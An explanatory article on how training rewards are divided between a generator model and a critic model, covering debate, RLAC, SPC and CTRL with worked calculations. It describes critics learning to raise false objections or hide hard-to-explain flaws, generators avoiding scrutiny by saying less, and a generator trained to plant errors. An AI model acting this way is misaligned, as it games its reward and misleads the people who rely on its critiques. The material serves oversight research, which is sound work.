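# Dividing training rewards between a model that answers and a model that criticises

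## The generator, the critic and the reward they share

Self-critique training is a method for improving language models in which a generator answers a question and a critic describes what is wrong with the answer. The two may be separate models or one model given different prompts. Developers then train both roles by reinforcement learning, which uses scores to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The reward allocation is the rule that sets how much reward each role receives for each possible outcome of the exchange. A badly chosen allocation can train the critic to report flaws that do not exist.

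Researchers are interested in critics because people struggle to find all the flaws in a model's work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of spotting every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on human approval may learn to write answers that look good but contain errors people systematically miss. A critique shows the person checking where to look. It can also inform the judge, the fallible person or model whose decision sets the reward.

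Researchers also call the generator the actor, solver, policy or prover. The critic here writes prose, unlike the critic in reinforcement-learning textbooks, which is a value network.

### One round of training

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a small example of the text involved. The source passage is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself and turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The question is where the story is set, and the first answer is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game, and the revised answer is a medieval kingdom in Minecraft.

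Nobody in that study attached a reward to the exchange. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, did so for creative writing and research reports, and their procedure contains all the parts of the loop:

1. The generator writes a first answer to an instruction.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of that one answer.
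3. The generator revises the answer once under each critique.
4. A judge model reads the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the revision followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.
5. An update to the critic's weights makes the high-scoring critiques more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
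6. The updated critic writes fresh critiques. Where a comparison prefers the revision to the first answer, the pair becomes training data that pushes the generator towards writing the better version straight away.

Then the round starts again with the new generator and the new critic.

The fifth step needs a definition of "high-scoring". A score of 6 means little by itself, because some answers are easy to criticise and some are not. The usual solution comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares each output only with the others in its group. If critique $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

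$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four critiques of one answer score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first critique more probable and the last less probable, and gives the two in the middle no push either way.

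Scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same update. If all four critiques earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that answer. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. The critic therefore learns only from differences in reward between critiques of the same answer, so a bonus given equally to all of them has no effect on the update.

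### What an allocation can pay for

Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer, $c$ for the critique, $y'$ for the revision if there is one, and $j$ for the judge's decision. An allocation is then a pair of functions, one for each role:

$$r_G(x, y, c, y', j) \quad \text{and} \quad r_C(x, y, c, y', j)$$

Most real allocations ignore some of these inputs. Kim and colleagues use the judge's 1-to-10 score as $r_C$, but give the generator no numerical reward, only a preference between two of its own texts. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer key to mark both $y$ and $y'$ as right or wrong, and the critic's reward can be any function of those marks and the critic's own verdict. The generator is frozen, so $r_G$ has no effect.

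Four kinds of rule for dividing the reward recur in this literature. Under opposed rewards, the critic gains whatever the generator loses. An improvement reward depends on how good the answer is after revision, and an accuracy reward depends on whether the critic's verdict was right. Threshold routing gives the reward to the generator if a score clears a cut-off and to the critic otherwise.

Whatever the rule, a critique can end in one of four ways:

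| | Critic reports a flaw | Critic reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is flawed** | Real flaw reported | Real flaw missed |
| **Answer is sound** | Sound answer wrongly faulted (a false positive) | Sound answer passed |

When the actual correctness of the answer (the ground truth) is known, each cell can be given a different reward. This is possible for maths problems with an answer key and programs with good tests. For most writing, advice and research, the judge has only the text to go on. When the critic objects (the left-hand column), the judge can uphold or reject the objection. When the critic reports nothing, a missed flaw and a correctly passed answer look identical, so no rule can reward one without rewarding the other. The judge can also go wrong when the critic objects. Saunders and colleagues list among their study's limitations that a misleading critique of a good answer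 may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

Raters may not notice when a critique leaves out an important problem. Partly for this reason, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, created their own ground truth by paying contractors to insert bugs into working code. Because the bugs were recorded, raters could see when a critique missed one.

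A critic can reject a flawed answer for a reason unrelated to the flaw, and the table doesn't show this because an answer key counts it as a success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on supervising models has tested whether judges reach the correct yes-or-no decision, and far less has tested whether they identify the true problem. Reasoning can also be coherent and still support the wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models acting as judges, annotators read the reasons the models gave for wrong verdicts. They could infer the model's wrong verdict from 87% of these reasons and the right verdict from only 2%. *R-Align* (2026) therefore gives a reward only when the verdict is right and a second model has approved the reasoning.

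### A hundred answers

To illustrate the effect of an allocation, suppose a generator writes 100 answers, 70 of them sound and 30 flawed. The critic can object to any answer or let it pass. A judge without an answer key rules on each objection, upholding 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones.

An objection counts as true if it names a real flaw and as false if it faults a sound answer. The example leaves out objections that correctly reject an answer but for the wrong reason. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they describe a fairly good judge. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models that searched flawed reasoning unaided caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Confirming a flaw that has already been pointed out should be easier than finding it, so 90% is not unrealistic.

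In this set-up, the critic sees more than twice as many sound answers as flawed ones, as the critic of any reasonably competent generator will. The set-up also assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed however the critic writes. That is optimistic, because a critic rewarded for convincing the judge may also become more convincing when its objections are false.

### Critics trained by imitation

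The first critics of this kind were trained without a reward. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained theirs by behavioural cloning, meaning that the model learned to imitate critiques written by people. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short story, encyclopaedia entry or news article, and the dataset had over 6,000 such questions and summaries. The same model learned to write summaries, critique them and revise them. It also learned to judge whether a summary had any flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. Because one model learned all these tasks together, the critic should have had whatever relevant knowledge the generator had.

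The critic had to produce a critique whenever it was asked, even if the summary was perfect. A separate score, the probability it gave to the verdict "flawed", determined whether to ask for one.

The researchers then tested whether the critiques helped people. Labellers received a long passage and a summary, and wrote down as many flaws as they could find. Half of them also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws. For summaries the model wrote, unassisted labellers found something to criticise in 54% of cases and assisted labellers in 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

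Those figures alone don't show that assisted labellers checked better, because a labeller who sees eight objections may accept some bad ones. So the study included summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a hidden flaw known to its writer. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The writers also judged the rest of the critiques that labellers submitted, and accepted 71% from the assisted group and 73% from the unassisted group.

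Assisted labellers wrote more critiques altogether, and the share that were invalid held steady, so the number of invalid critiques rose. The averages in the paper imply an increase from a little over 0.2 per summary to roughly 0.4. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which is a worthwhile gain, but it came with some extra false critiques even though the critic had no incentive to invent flaws and a person filtered its output.

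### Recognising a flaw and naming it

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's ability to write a critique of a summary kept up with its ability to estimate whether the summary was flawed. This comparison produced the finding with the longest influence.

They measured discrimination and critique by using each to choose between two answers to the same question. For discrimination, they kept the answer that the model considered less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model wrote one criticism of each answer, a person rated each criticism for validity and severity, and they kept the answer whose criticism was rated lower. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model's verdicts contain information that its critiques don't convey.

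On summaries, this gap was positive and stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. On the synthetic tasks, where a program could check everything, it was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading comprehension. In its summary of the work, OpenAI referred to problems that the models "can't or don't articulate".

That reading goes slightly beyond what was measured. The paper notes that the verdict may rest on cues that are not flaws, such as a writing style typical of a careless labeller, in which case there is no hidden criticism to bring out. On the other hand, humans checked every criticism in the critique method and nothing in the verdict method, which should have favoured critiques, yet critiques still did worse on summaries. The verdict method also did better when the largest model had to pick the honest summary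 from a pair in which the other was deliberately misleading. The model's flaw probability was a better guide than the helpfulness score of its best critique, however many critiques the researchers sampled.

More recent models show related gaps. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models' reasons for preferring one answer to another with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini reached the right verdict about equally often, but o3-mini's overlap with the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only around 0.4 of the experts' reasons, and training on verdicts alone reduced the overlap.

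Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning that models write before they answer. On school-level problems, versions of DeepSeek's R1 openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55–78% they left it uncorrected and still gave the correct final answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small Qwen model openly corrected many of the same errors, and models almost never reached the correct answer without an open correction when the mistakes were their own.

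### From imitation to reward

Imitation was a poor tool for closing such a gap. It trains a critic to write what labellers wrote, and labellers can't demonstrate how to criticise a flaw they never notice. Saunders and colleagues said their own critic was unlikely to write anything that no labeller would have written. With reinforcement learning, the critic proposes criticisms and people only have to recognise the good ones. Their example is a common security vulnerability that nobody has yet discovered. No labeller would mark code as containing it, but a programmer might well confirm it once a critique had pointed to the line.

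Another worry was that if the generator's reward depends on what critics can explain to a judge, it loses no reward for flaws that no critic can put into words, so training will favour answers with those flaws. In an appendix they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues conclude that developers should improve critique ability as much as possible. McAleese and colleagues then trained CriticGPT, a critic of computer code, in 2024 using rewards derived from human ratings.

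By the 2022 paper's definition, a critic with no gap can explain what is wrong with every flawed answer and cannot produce a convincing criticism of a sound one. Rewarding objections that a judge upholds encourages the critic to explain flaws, but does nothing to discourage convincing criticism of sound answers. The researchers did not know whether their encouraging results would hold if both roles were trained with reinforcement learning. They sketched the simplest rule for trying it, a two-step version of debate in which an answer counts as good if and only if a person finds the critique of it unhelpful.

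## Paying the critic what the generator loses

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the full version of that two-step rule. Two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The rewards are zero-sum, meaning that one model gains what the other loses. Giving the winner 1 and the loser 0 has the same effect, because subtracting a half from each reward makes them sum to zero without changing the training.

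"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two players, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports but can still settle this last point. A player can defeat an opponent who has offered several arguments by showing a flaw in just one, so each player has a reason to attack the weakest argument first.

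With one answer and one critique, the game amounts to a search for an answer $y$ to the question $x$ that the judge $J$ accepts whatever critique $c$ comes back:

$$\exists y \;\; \forall c: \quad J(x, y, c) = 1$$

Training on approval alone rewards only answers that the judge accepts unaided. Irving and colleagues compare this kind of training and debate to levels of difficulty in complexity theory. Approval alone corresponds to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and each extra round of debate moves up a level. With enough rounds, perfect players could lead a judge with limited computing power to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The researchers offer this as an analogy, since neither models nor people play perfectly.

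The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its one experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge. Shown six random pixels of an image, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the classifier sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. The players chose pixels by searching through possible moves, so the experiment shows that honesty was the stronger strategy in this game, but not that training would find it.

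Training models to be convincing sounds uncomfortably close to training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of rewarding both players when both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base it on. The players could earn the reward by telling consistent lies and not challenging each other's lies.

### What a shared payoff costs

In 2020, researchers discussing debate extended this objection to any payoff the two players share. Suppose a critic notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the critic's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The critic's best choice depends on what each player receives when the judge is confused.

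To put numbers on this, let the critic's chance of winning be 50% if it keeps quiet, and 55% if it speaks and the judge follows. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a point each, speaking earns on average

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.545$$

which beats 0.5. If confusion counts as a loss for both players, speaking earns only $0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$, and the critic does slightly better by hiding the flaw. The margin is thin, and a critic with less than a 45% chance of winning would still speak. Under the draw rule, speaking is the better choice from any starting point.

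A penalty for inconclusive debates should encourage clear arguments, but it also discourages critics from raising flaws that are hard to explain, which a judge is unlikely to find alone. A bonus for both players when both give good answers also discourages criticism, since a critic that exposes a bad answer forfeits the bonus. In general, if a critic that exposes a flaw gains $g$ from the generator but loses $b$ from a shared reward, it keeps quiet whenever $b$ is larger than $g$. If the critic's reward is instead exactly what the generator loses, there is no shared reward and $b$ is zero.

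*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* instead proposed scoring that was not zero-sum, to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. Its author later conceded that the post gave little argument for the proposal. If a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring rule.

However, opposed rewards don't guarantee opposed behaviour. Two players with opposite interests will favour the same move if they disagree about its effects and each predicts a gain. For instance, both might favour a vague statement because each predicts that the judge will read it in that player's favour. Two copies of one model are less likely to make such conflicting predictions.

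### The advantage of a false objection

One acknowledged weakness of the 2020 argument is that some things look like flaws but aren't, and these give the critic too large an advantage. In the earlier example, 70 answers are sound and 30 are flawed, and the judge upholds 90% of true objections and 20% of false ones. If the critic earns 1 for every upheld objection and the generator earns 1 for every other answer, a critic that objects only to the flawed answers earns 27. A critic that objects to everything earns 41, and the extra 14 come from sound answers for which the generator loses its reward. The critic earns nothing for either a rejected objection or silence, so it loses nothing by objecting.

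Debate in its original form puts less pressure on players to attack answers they believe are right, because both may give the same answer. A critic whose only job is to find fault has no honest way to win against a sound answer. Irving and colleagues point out that a losing player in a win-or-lose game has a reason to gamble, either on a subtle argument that might prove important or on a misleading one. They suggest letting the judge award any score $a$ between −1 and 1 and giving the opponent $-a$. A losing player would then have a reason to avoid gambles that make its average result worse.

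The remedy proposed in 2020 was to let the generator answer the objection and the critic reply. This helps only if the generator can explain why the objection fails and the judge can follow the explanation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, sets out what debate would still need, including good human input, guarantees that training explores the available strategies well enough, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither side can locate.

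### Letting a check decide

Another remedy is to base the decision on a validator, an outside check that settles one specific claim, instead of on the judge's overall impression. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, builds opposed rewards around such a check.

Their derivation starts from what it means for a long answer to be correct. A biography is correct if every claim in it is true, and a program is correct if it handles every possible input. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of all such criteria for question $x$, and let $R(x, y, c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it fails. The answer is fully correct when the product of all these values is 1. Since each value is either 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

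$$\prod_{c \in \mathcal{C}(x)} R(x, y, c) = \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}(x)} R(x, y, c)$$

So it's enough to look at the criterion on which the answer does worst. Finding it by brute force would mean testing everything, which is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program with endless possible inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore train a critic $C$ to name a criterion that the answer of generator $G$ is likely to fail:

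$$\max_{G} \; \min_{C} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y, c) \right]$$

The generator's reward is $r_G = R$ and the critic's is $r_C = 1 - R$, so training pushes the generator to maximise the expected value of $R$ and the critic to minimise it. This game has the same solution as the original problem only if the critic finds a failed criterion whenever one exists. A real critic misses some, and the generator then receives full reward for a flawed answer.

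For biographies, one round of training works like this:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic picks the sentence with the clearest factual error, gives a reason, and states the wrong claim in no more than eight words. It does this four times per biography.
3. The validator confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence. Then it checks the claim against Wikipedia, using part of an automatic fact-checking method called FactScore.
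4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If the claim is true, or the biography never made it, the critic earns 0 and the generator 1.
5. The rulings become pairs of better and worse outputs, and both models learn from them.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works from comparisons and needs no numerical score. Given a preferred output $z^+$ and a rejected output $z^-$, it minimises

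$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(z^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-)} \right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives an output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability an earlier copy of the model gives it, $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model favours $z^+$ over $z^-$ more strongly than the earlier copy did. For the generator, $z^+$ is a biography that survived the critic's objection, and $z^-$ is a biography of the same person that did not. For the critic, $z^+$ is an objection the validator upheld, and $z^-$ is an objection to the same biography that it rejected.

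An example in the paper shows the intended change in the critic. A biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud described her as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the opening sentence, which called her a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

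### Results on biographies and code

The generator and the critic both started from the same small open model, Qwen3, in versions with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Training used 120 people and testing used 50 others. The main measure was the share of claims in a biography that FactScore found to be true. These are the results for the 8-billion version writing eight sentences:

| Training method | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true | Checks during training |
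|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model that scores the whole text (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim (FactTune-FS) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than checking every claim, with less than a fifth of the checks. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, and the critic sent only four of them to the validator. Over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter version, RLAC averaged 0.831 and checking every claim averaged 0.793, so the lead is probably not luck. But FactScore was both the validator in training and the measure in the final test, so any systematic mistake it makes would have affected the training and gone undetected in the test.

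The improvement was smaller for code. Wu and colleagues trained on 2,000 programming problems, and the stronger starting model's average score over five benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that runs a full set of tests on every program reached 55.9 after training on about 22,000 problems. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training, and the other method ran about 7.86 million. Tests take little compute to run, so the saving matters less here than for fact-checking.

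### Trained critics and fixed critics

Keeping the critic fixed would be simpler, and the generator would still face objections. Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with a version in which they froze the critic and trained only the generator. Irving and colleagues had worried that when both players train, they could learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a player that starts lying again.

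With the 4-billion-parameter model, the main measure, the share of claims that were true, was no lower with a frozen critic (0.825) than with a trained one (0.817). But under the frozen critic, the generator had partly learned to avoid objections by saying less. It stated 17.8 true claims per biography, down from 19.6 before any training, compared with 21.6 under the trained critic.

The validator's rulings during training support the same conclusion. The share of objections it rejected rose quickly to about 81% with the frozen critic and more slowly to about 60% with the trained one. More accurate biographies would also raise this share, but the two generators ended with nearly the same proportion of false claims, so the frozen critic was worse at finding the errors that remained. By the end, most of the trained critic's objections were wrong too, even though the biographies still contained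 nearly five false claims on average.

On code, the share of tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds for the frozen critic, but stayed above 39% for the trained one. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the generator scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one. That is a difference of only two problems, so the falling detection rate is better evidence for training the critic than the final score.

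### What an invalid objection earns

In RLAC, the critic gets no reward for a false objection, however convincing, because the validator examines the disputed claim and ignores the critic's reasons. The check that the claim appears in the text prevents the critic from winning by attributing to the generator a false statement it never made. For code, the critic supplies a test input but not the expected output. The validator runs the input through a reference program, which shows whether the input is valid and what the correct output is, and then through the generator's program.

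With a perfect validator, all four objections to a flawless biography earn 0, so DPO has no preference pair to train on and the critic's habits don't change. With the judge who upholds 20% of false objections, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%, if the rulings are independent. In nearly all of those cases the judge also rejects at least one objection, so DPO has a pair and trains the critic towards the false objections that the judge upheld.

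The instructions require the critic to name an error every time, and it can't earn a reward by reporting that there is none. Even with a perfect validator, then, it learns which objection is most likely to be upheld, not how to recognise a sound answer. That is useful during training, but a person who read the critiques without the validator's rulings would find an error claimed in every text.

The protection depends on the validator's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues replaced its rulings with random ones, the share of true claims fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Consistent errors would be more dangerous than random ones, because a critic can learn to predict them. If the validator were consistently wrong about some kind of claim, it would reward the critic for finding claims of that kind.

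The code experiments used an imperfect validator of this kind. Another language model wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept those that passed the dataset's original tests. A reference program can pass those tests and still fail on the unusual inputs that a good critic looks for. When that happens, a correct answer counts as wrong. Instructions can also be ambiguous. One example in the paper asks for a function that resizes a drawing canvas, "filling the new area with empty pixels". The generator returned a blank canvas, and the trained critic objected that the old drawing should have survived. That is the natural reading, but the validator supports the objection only if the reference program also keeps the old drawing. Using reference programs from GPT-4o, a model from a different company, gave almost the same average score (56.5 against 56.6), so the results don't seem to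 depend on mistakes shared within one family of models.

Opposed rewards can therefore work for facts and programs without encouraging false objections. Most advice, research and creative writing can't be checked against an encyclopaedia entry or reference program, so opposed rewards there depend on a judge who can be misled.

### A generator that plants errors

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also sets the two rewards against each other, but its generator inserts errors instead of solving problems. A separate model, the solver, first writes a step-by-step solution to a maths problem. A "sneaky generator" then rewrites one correct step to contain an error. In one example, the solver converts the binary number 1011001 to 1121 in base 4, and the sneaky generator changes the result to 11121. The critic reads the solution up to and including the changed step and labels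 that step right or wrong. If it catches the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

The generator could earn reward by making a harmless change, which the critic would be right to accept. To prevent this, the solver finishes the problem several times from both the original step and the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. Attempts that fail this test count against the generator. When the researchers left those failures out of its training but still rewarded it for fooling the critic, the share of its altered steps that made the solver fail fell from 21.5% before the game began to 12.1%.

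To keep the critic from objecting to everything, Chen and colleagues also mixed in correct steps and gave it a positive reward for accepting them. No opponent gains or loses on those steps, so this part of the training rewards accuracy.

Each player started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate examples of its role. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people have marked the errors, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of the game and to 77.7% after two. Models had made the ProcessBench errors by accident, so practice on deliberately planted errors also made the critic better at finding natural ones.

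The critic's balance between missing errors and faulting correct steps was less steady. On PRM800K, another set of marked solutions, the critic caught 86.1% of errors after the first round, up from 74.2%, but accepted 59.4% of correct steps, down from 67.8%. After the second round, it caught 76.9% of errors and accepted 74.8% of correct steps. On a third set, DeltaBench, the critic accepted more correct steps after the first round but missed more errors.

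The game also required the generator and critic to be well matched. After one round, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and further training with that pair lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers got their best result by pairing the improved generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

RLAC and SPC both make one role's gain the other's loss, but only RLAC trains a generator that is useful for answering questions. That generator gets more reward as its answers improve, because a better answer leaves the critic less to find. SPC's generator gets more reward as it gets better at spoiling correct work, and it is useful because it keeps supplying the critic with errors whose location is known. McAleese and colleagues obtained such errors by paying contractors to insert bugs. *Adversarial Training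 for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up the same contest for a process reward model, which labels each step of reasoning as right or wrong without writing a critique.

SPC never changes the solver's weights, so better answers have to come from using the trained critic. Chen and colleagues had the critic check a solver's work one step at a time, and the solver got up to five attempts at any step the critic rejected. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen solver improved from 78.0% to 83.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 14.4% to 17.7% on the harder AIME 2024 exam. A solver distilled from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH500 but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on AIME.

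## Paying the critic for the improvement it brings about

With opposed rewards, the critic gains nothing if the generator fixes the flaw. When the generator gets a chance to revise, developers can instead use an improvement reward, which rewards the critic according to how good the next draft is. A vague complaint then earns little, and so does a correct diagnosis that the generator can't act on. Developers also only have to check the revised answer, not judge whether the criticism was fair. For maths and code, they can do this with an answer key or tests.

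Rewarding the critic for the improvement it brings about gives the two roles a shared reward, which the 2020 discussion of debate warned would discourage criticism. That warning assumed the answer was final. If a revision follows, the critic earns its reward by exposing the flaw.

### A critic for code

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of computer programs this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called CTRL. The generator was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and its weights never changed. The critic started as a second copy of the same model. Each critique contained an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

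In the first part of training, the model wrote critiques after seeing each program's test results, and the researchers then trained the critic to imitate those critiques from the program alone. In the second part, the critic wrote eight critiques of each program, and the generator revised the program once for each critique. A critique received a reward of 1 if the resulting revision passed every test and 0 otherwise.

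This reward is noisy because a good critique gets no reward when the generator fails to fix its answer. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that trains an extra network to predict the reward, but the network's predictions were unstable. They then switched to the group comparison from *DeepSeekMath*, which doesn't need that network.

The results below are for CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. Every figure is a percentage of all the programs.

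| Critic | Correct after one revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points beyond imitation, and almost two-thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer correct programs. The critic's advice broke 38% of initially correct programs after imitation and 11% after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o repaired slightly more programs than the CTRL critic but broke more than twice as many.

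The advantage grew when the generator revised repeatedly, stopping once the critic judged the program correct. After five rounds, 16.2% of programs were correct with the CTRL critic, compared with 12.5% with GPT-4o as the critic and 9.2% with the untrained critic. The CTRL critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, whose share of correct programs rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the CTRL critic (33.4%).

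CTRL shows an early sign of the trouble that other researchers ran into. Xie and colleagues scored the critic's verdicts by F1, which falls when a critic misses cases or raises false alarms. Imitation raised the average F1 from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the critic only for the revision, raised it slightly further, to 69.1.

### Three ways to count an improvement

Xi and colleagues studied the same kind of reward on school maths problems, where the generator is right far more often. They used GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that solved 66% of the test questions without a critic. Write $m(y)$ for the mark that the answer key gives an answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. They tried three rewards for the critic. One is the mark of the revision, $m(y')$. Another is the change in the mark, $m(y') - m(y)$.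 The third, which they call the correction reward, pays most for a repair and a little for leaving a correct answer correct:

| First answer and revision | Mark of the revision | Change in the mark | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, then correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, then correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Correct, then flawed | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Flawed, then flawed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three rewards worked well. With the first two, the critic spoiled fewer correct answers as training went on, but it hardly got better at repairing flawed ones. Xi and colleagues call this critic too conservative because it mostly encouraged the generator to keep its answer. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive. It repaired more answers, but the rate at which it spoiled correct ones did not fall.

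The differences were modest. Xi and colleagues plot these rates as curves, without tabulating them, for all three rewards and for the remedy they later proposed. The repair rate lies between roughly 8% and 12%, the spoiling rate between about 1.8% and 2.6%, and accuracy after revision between about 77% and 80%.

The critic's verdicts show that each reward made it better at judging either sound answers or flawed ones, and worse at judging the other kind. The problem was that the critic had changed how readily it objected without learning to tell sound answers from flawed ones.

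### Why the critic becomes too cautious or too eager

A short calculation shows where the two habits come from. Let $p$ be the critic's estimate of the chance that an answer is flawed. Let $a$ be the chance that an objection to a flawed answer leads the generator to repair it, and $b$ the chance that an objection to a sound answer leads the generator to spoil it. Suppose the generator keeps its answer when the critic reports no flaw.

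When the reward is the mark of the revision, silence earns $1 - p$ on average, because the answer stays as it was. An objection earns $pa + (1-p)(1-b)$. Objecting is therefore the better choice when

$$pa > (1-p)\,b \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Under the correction reward, a sound answer that stays sound is worth only 0.2. Silence earns $0.2(1-p)$ and an objection earns $pa + 0.2(1-p)(1-b)$, so the condition becomes

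$$pa > 0.2\,(1-p)\,b \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{0.2\,b}{a + 0.2\,b}$$

If $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$, the first cut-off is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and the second is 0.04/0.44 = 1/11. A critic trained on the mark of the revision should therefore not object to an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong, but with the correction reward it should object even when the chance is 10%.

The earlier example of 100 answers, 70 sound and 30 flawed, shows how this affects a critic that can't tell them apart, for which $p$ is always 0.3. If the critic objects to everything, the generator repairs 12 answers and spoils 14, leaving 68 correct. If it stays silent, 70 are correct. The mark of the revision is therefore higher for silence, 70 to 68. The correction reward is 23.2 for objecting to everything (12 for the repairs and 0.2 for each of the 56 sound answers that survive) and only 14 for silence.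 It therefore trains the critic to object to everything, which leaves the generator with fewer correct answers than it started with.

A critic that objected only to the flawed answers would do best under either rule. The generator would then have 82 correct answers, which would score 82 under the first reward and 26 under the correction reward. So neither rule discourages good judgement, and why training didn't produce it needs further explanation.

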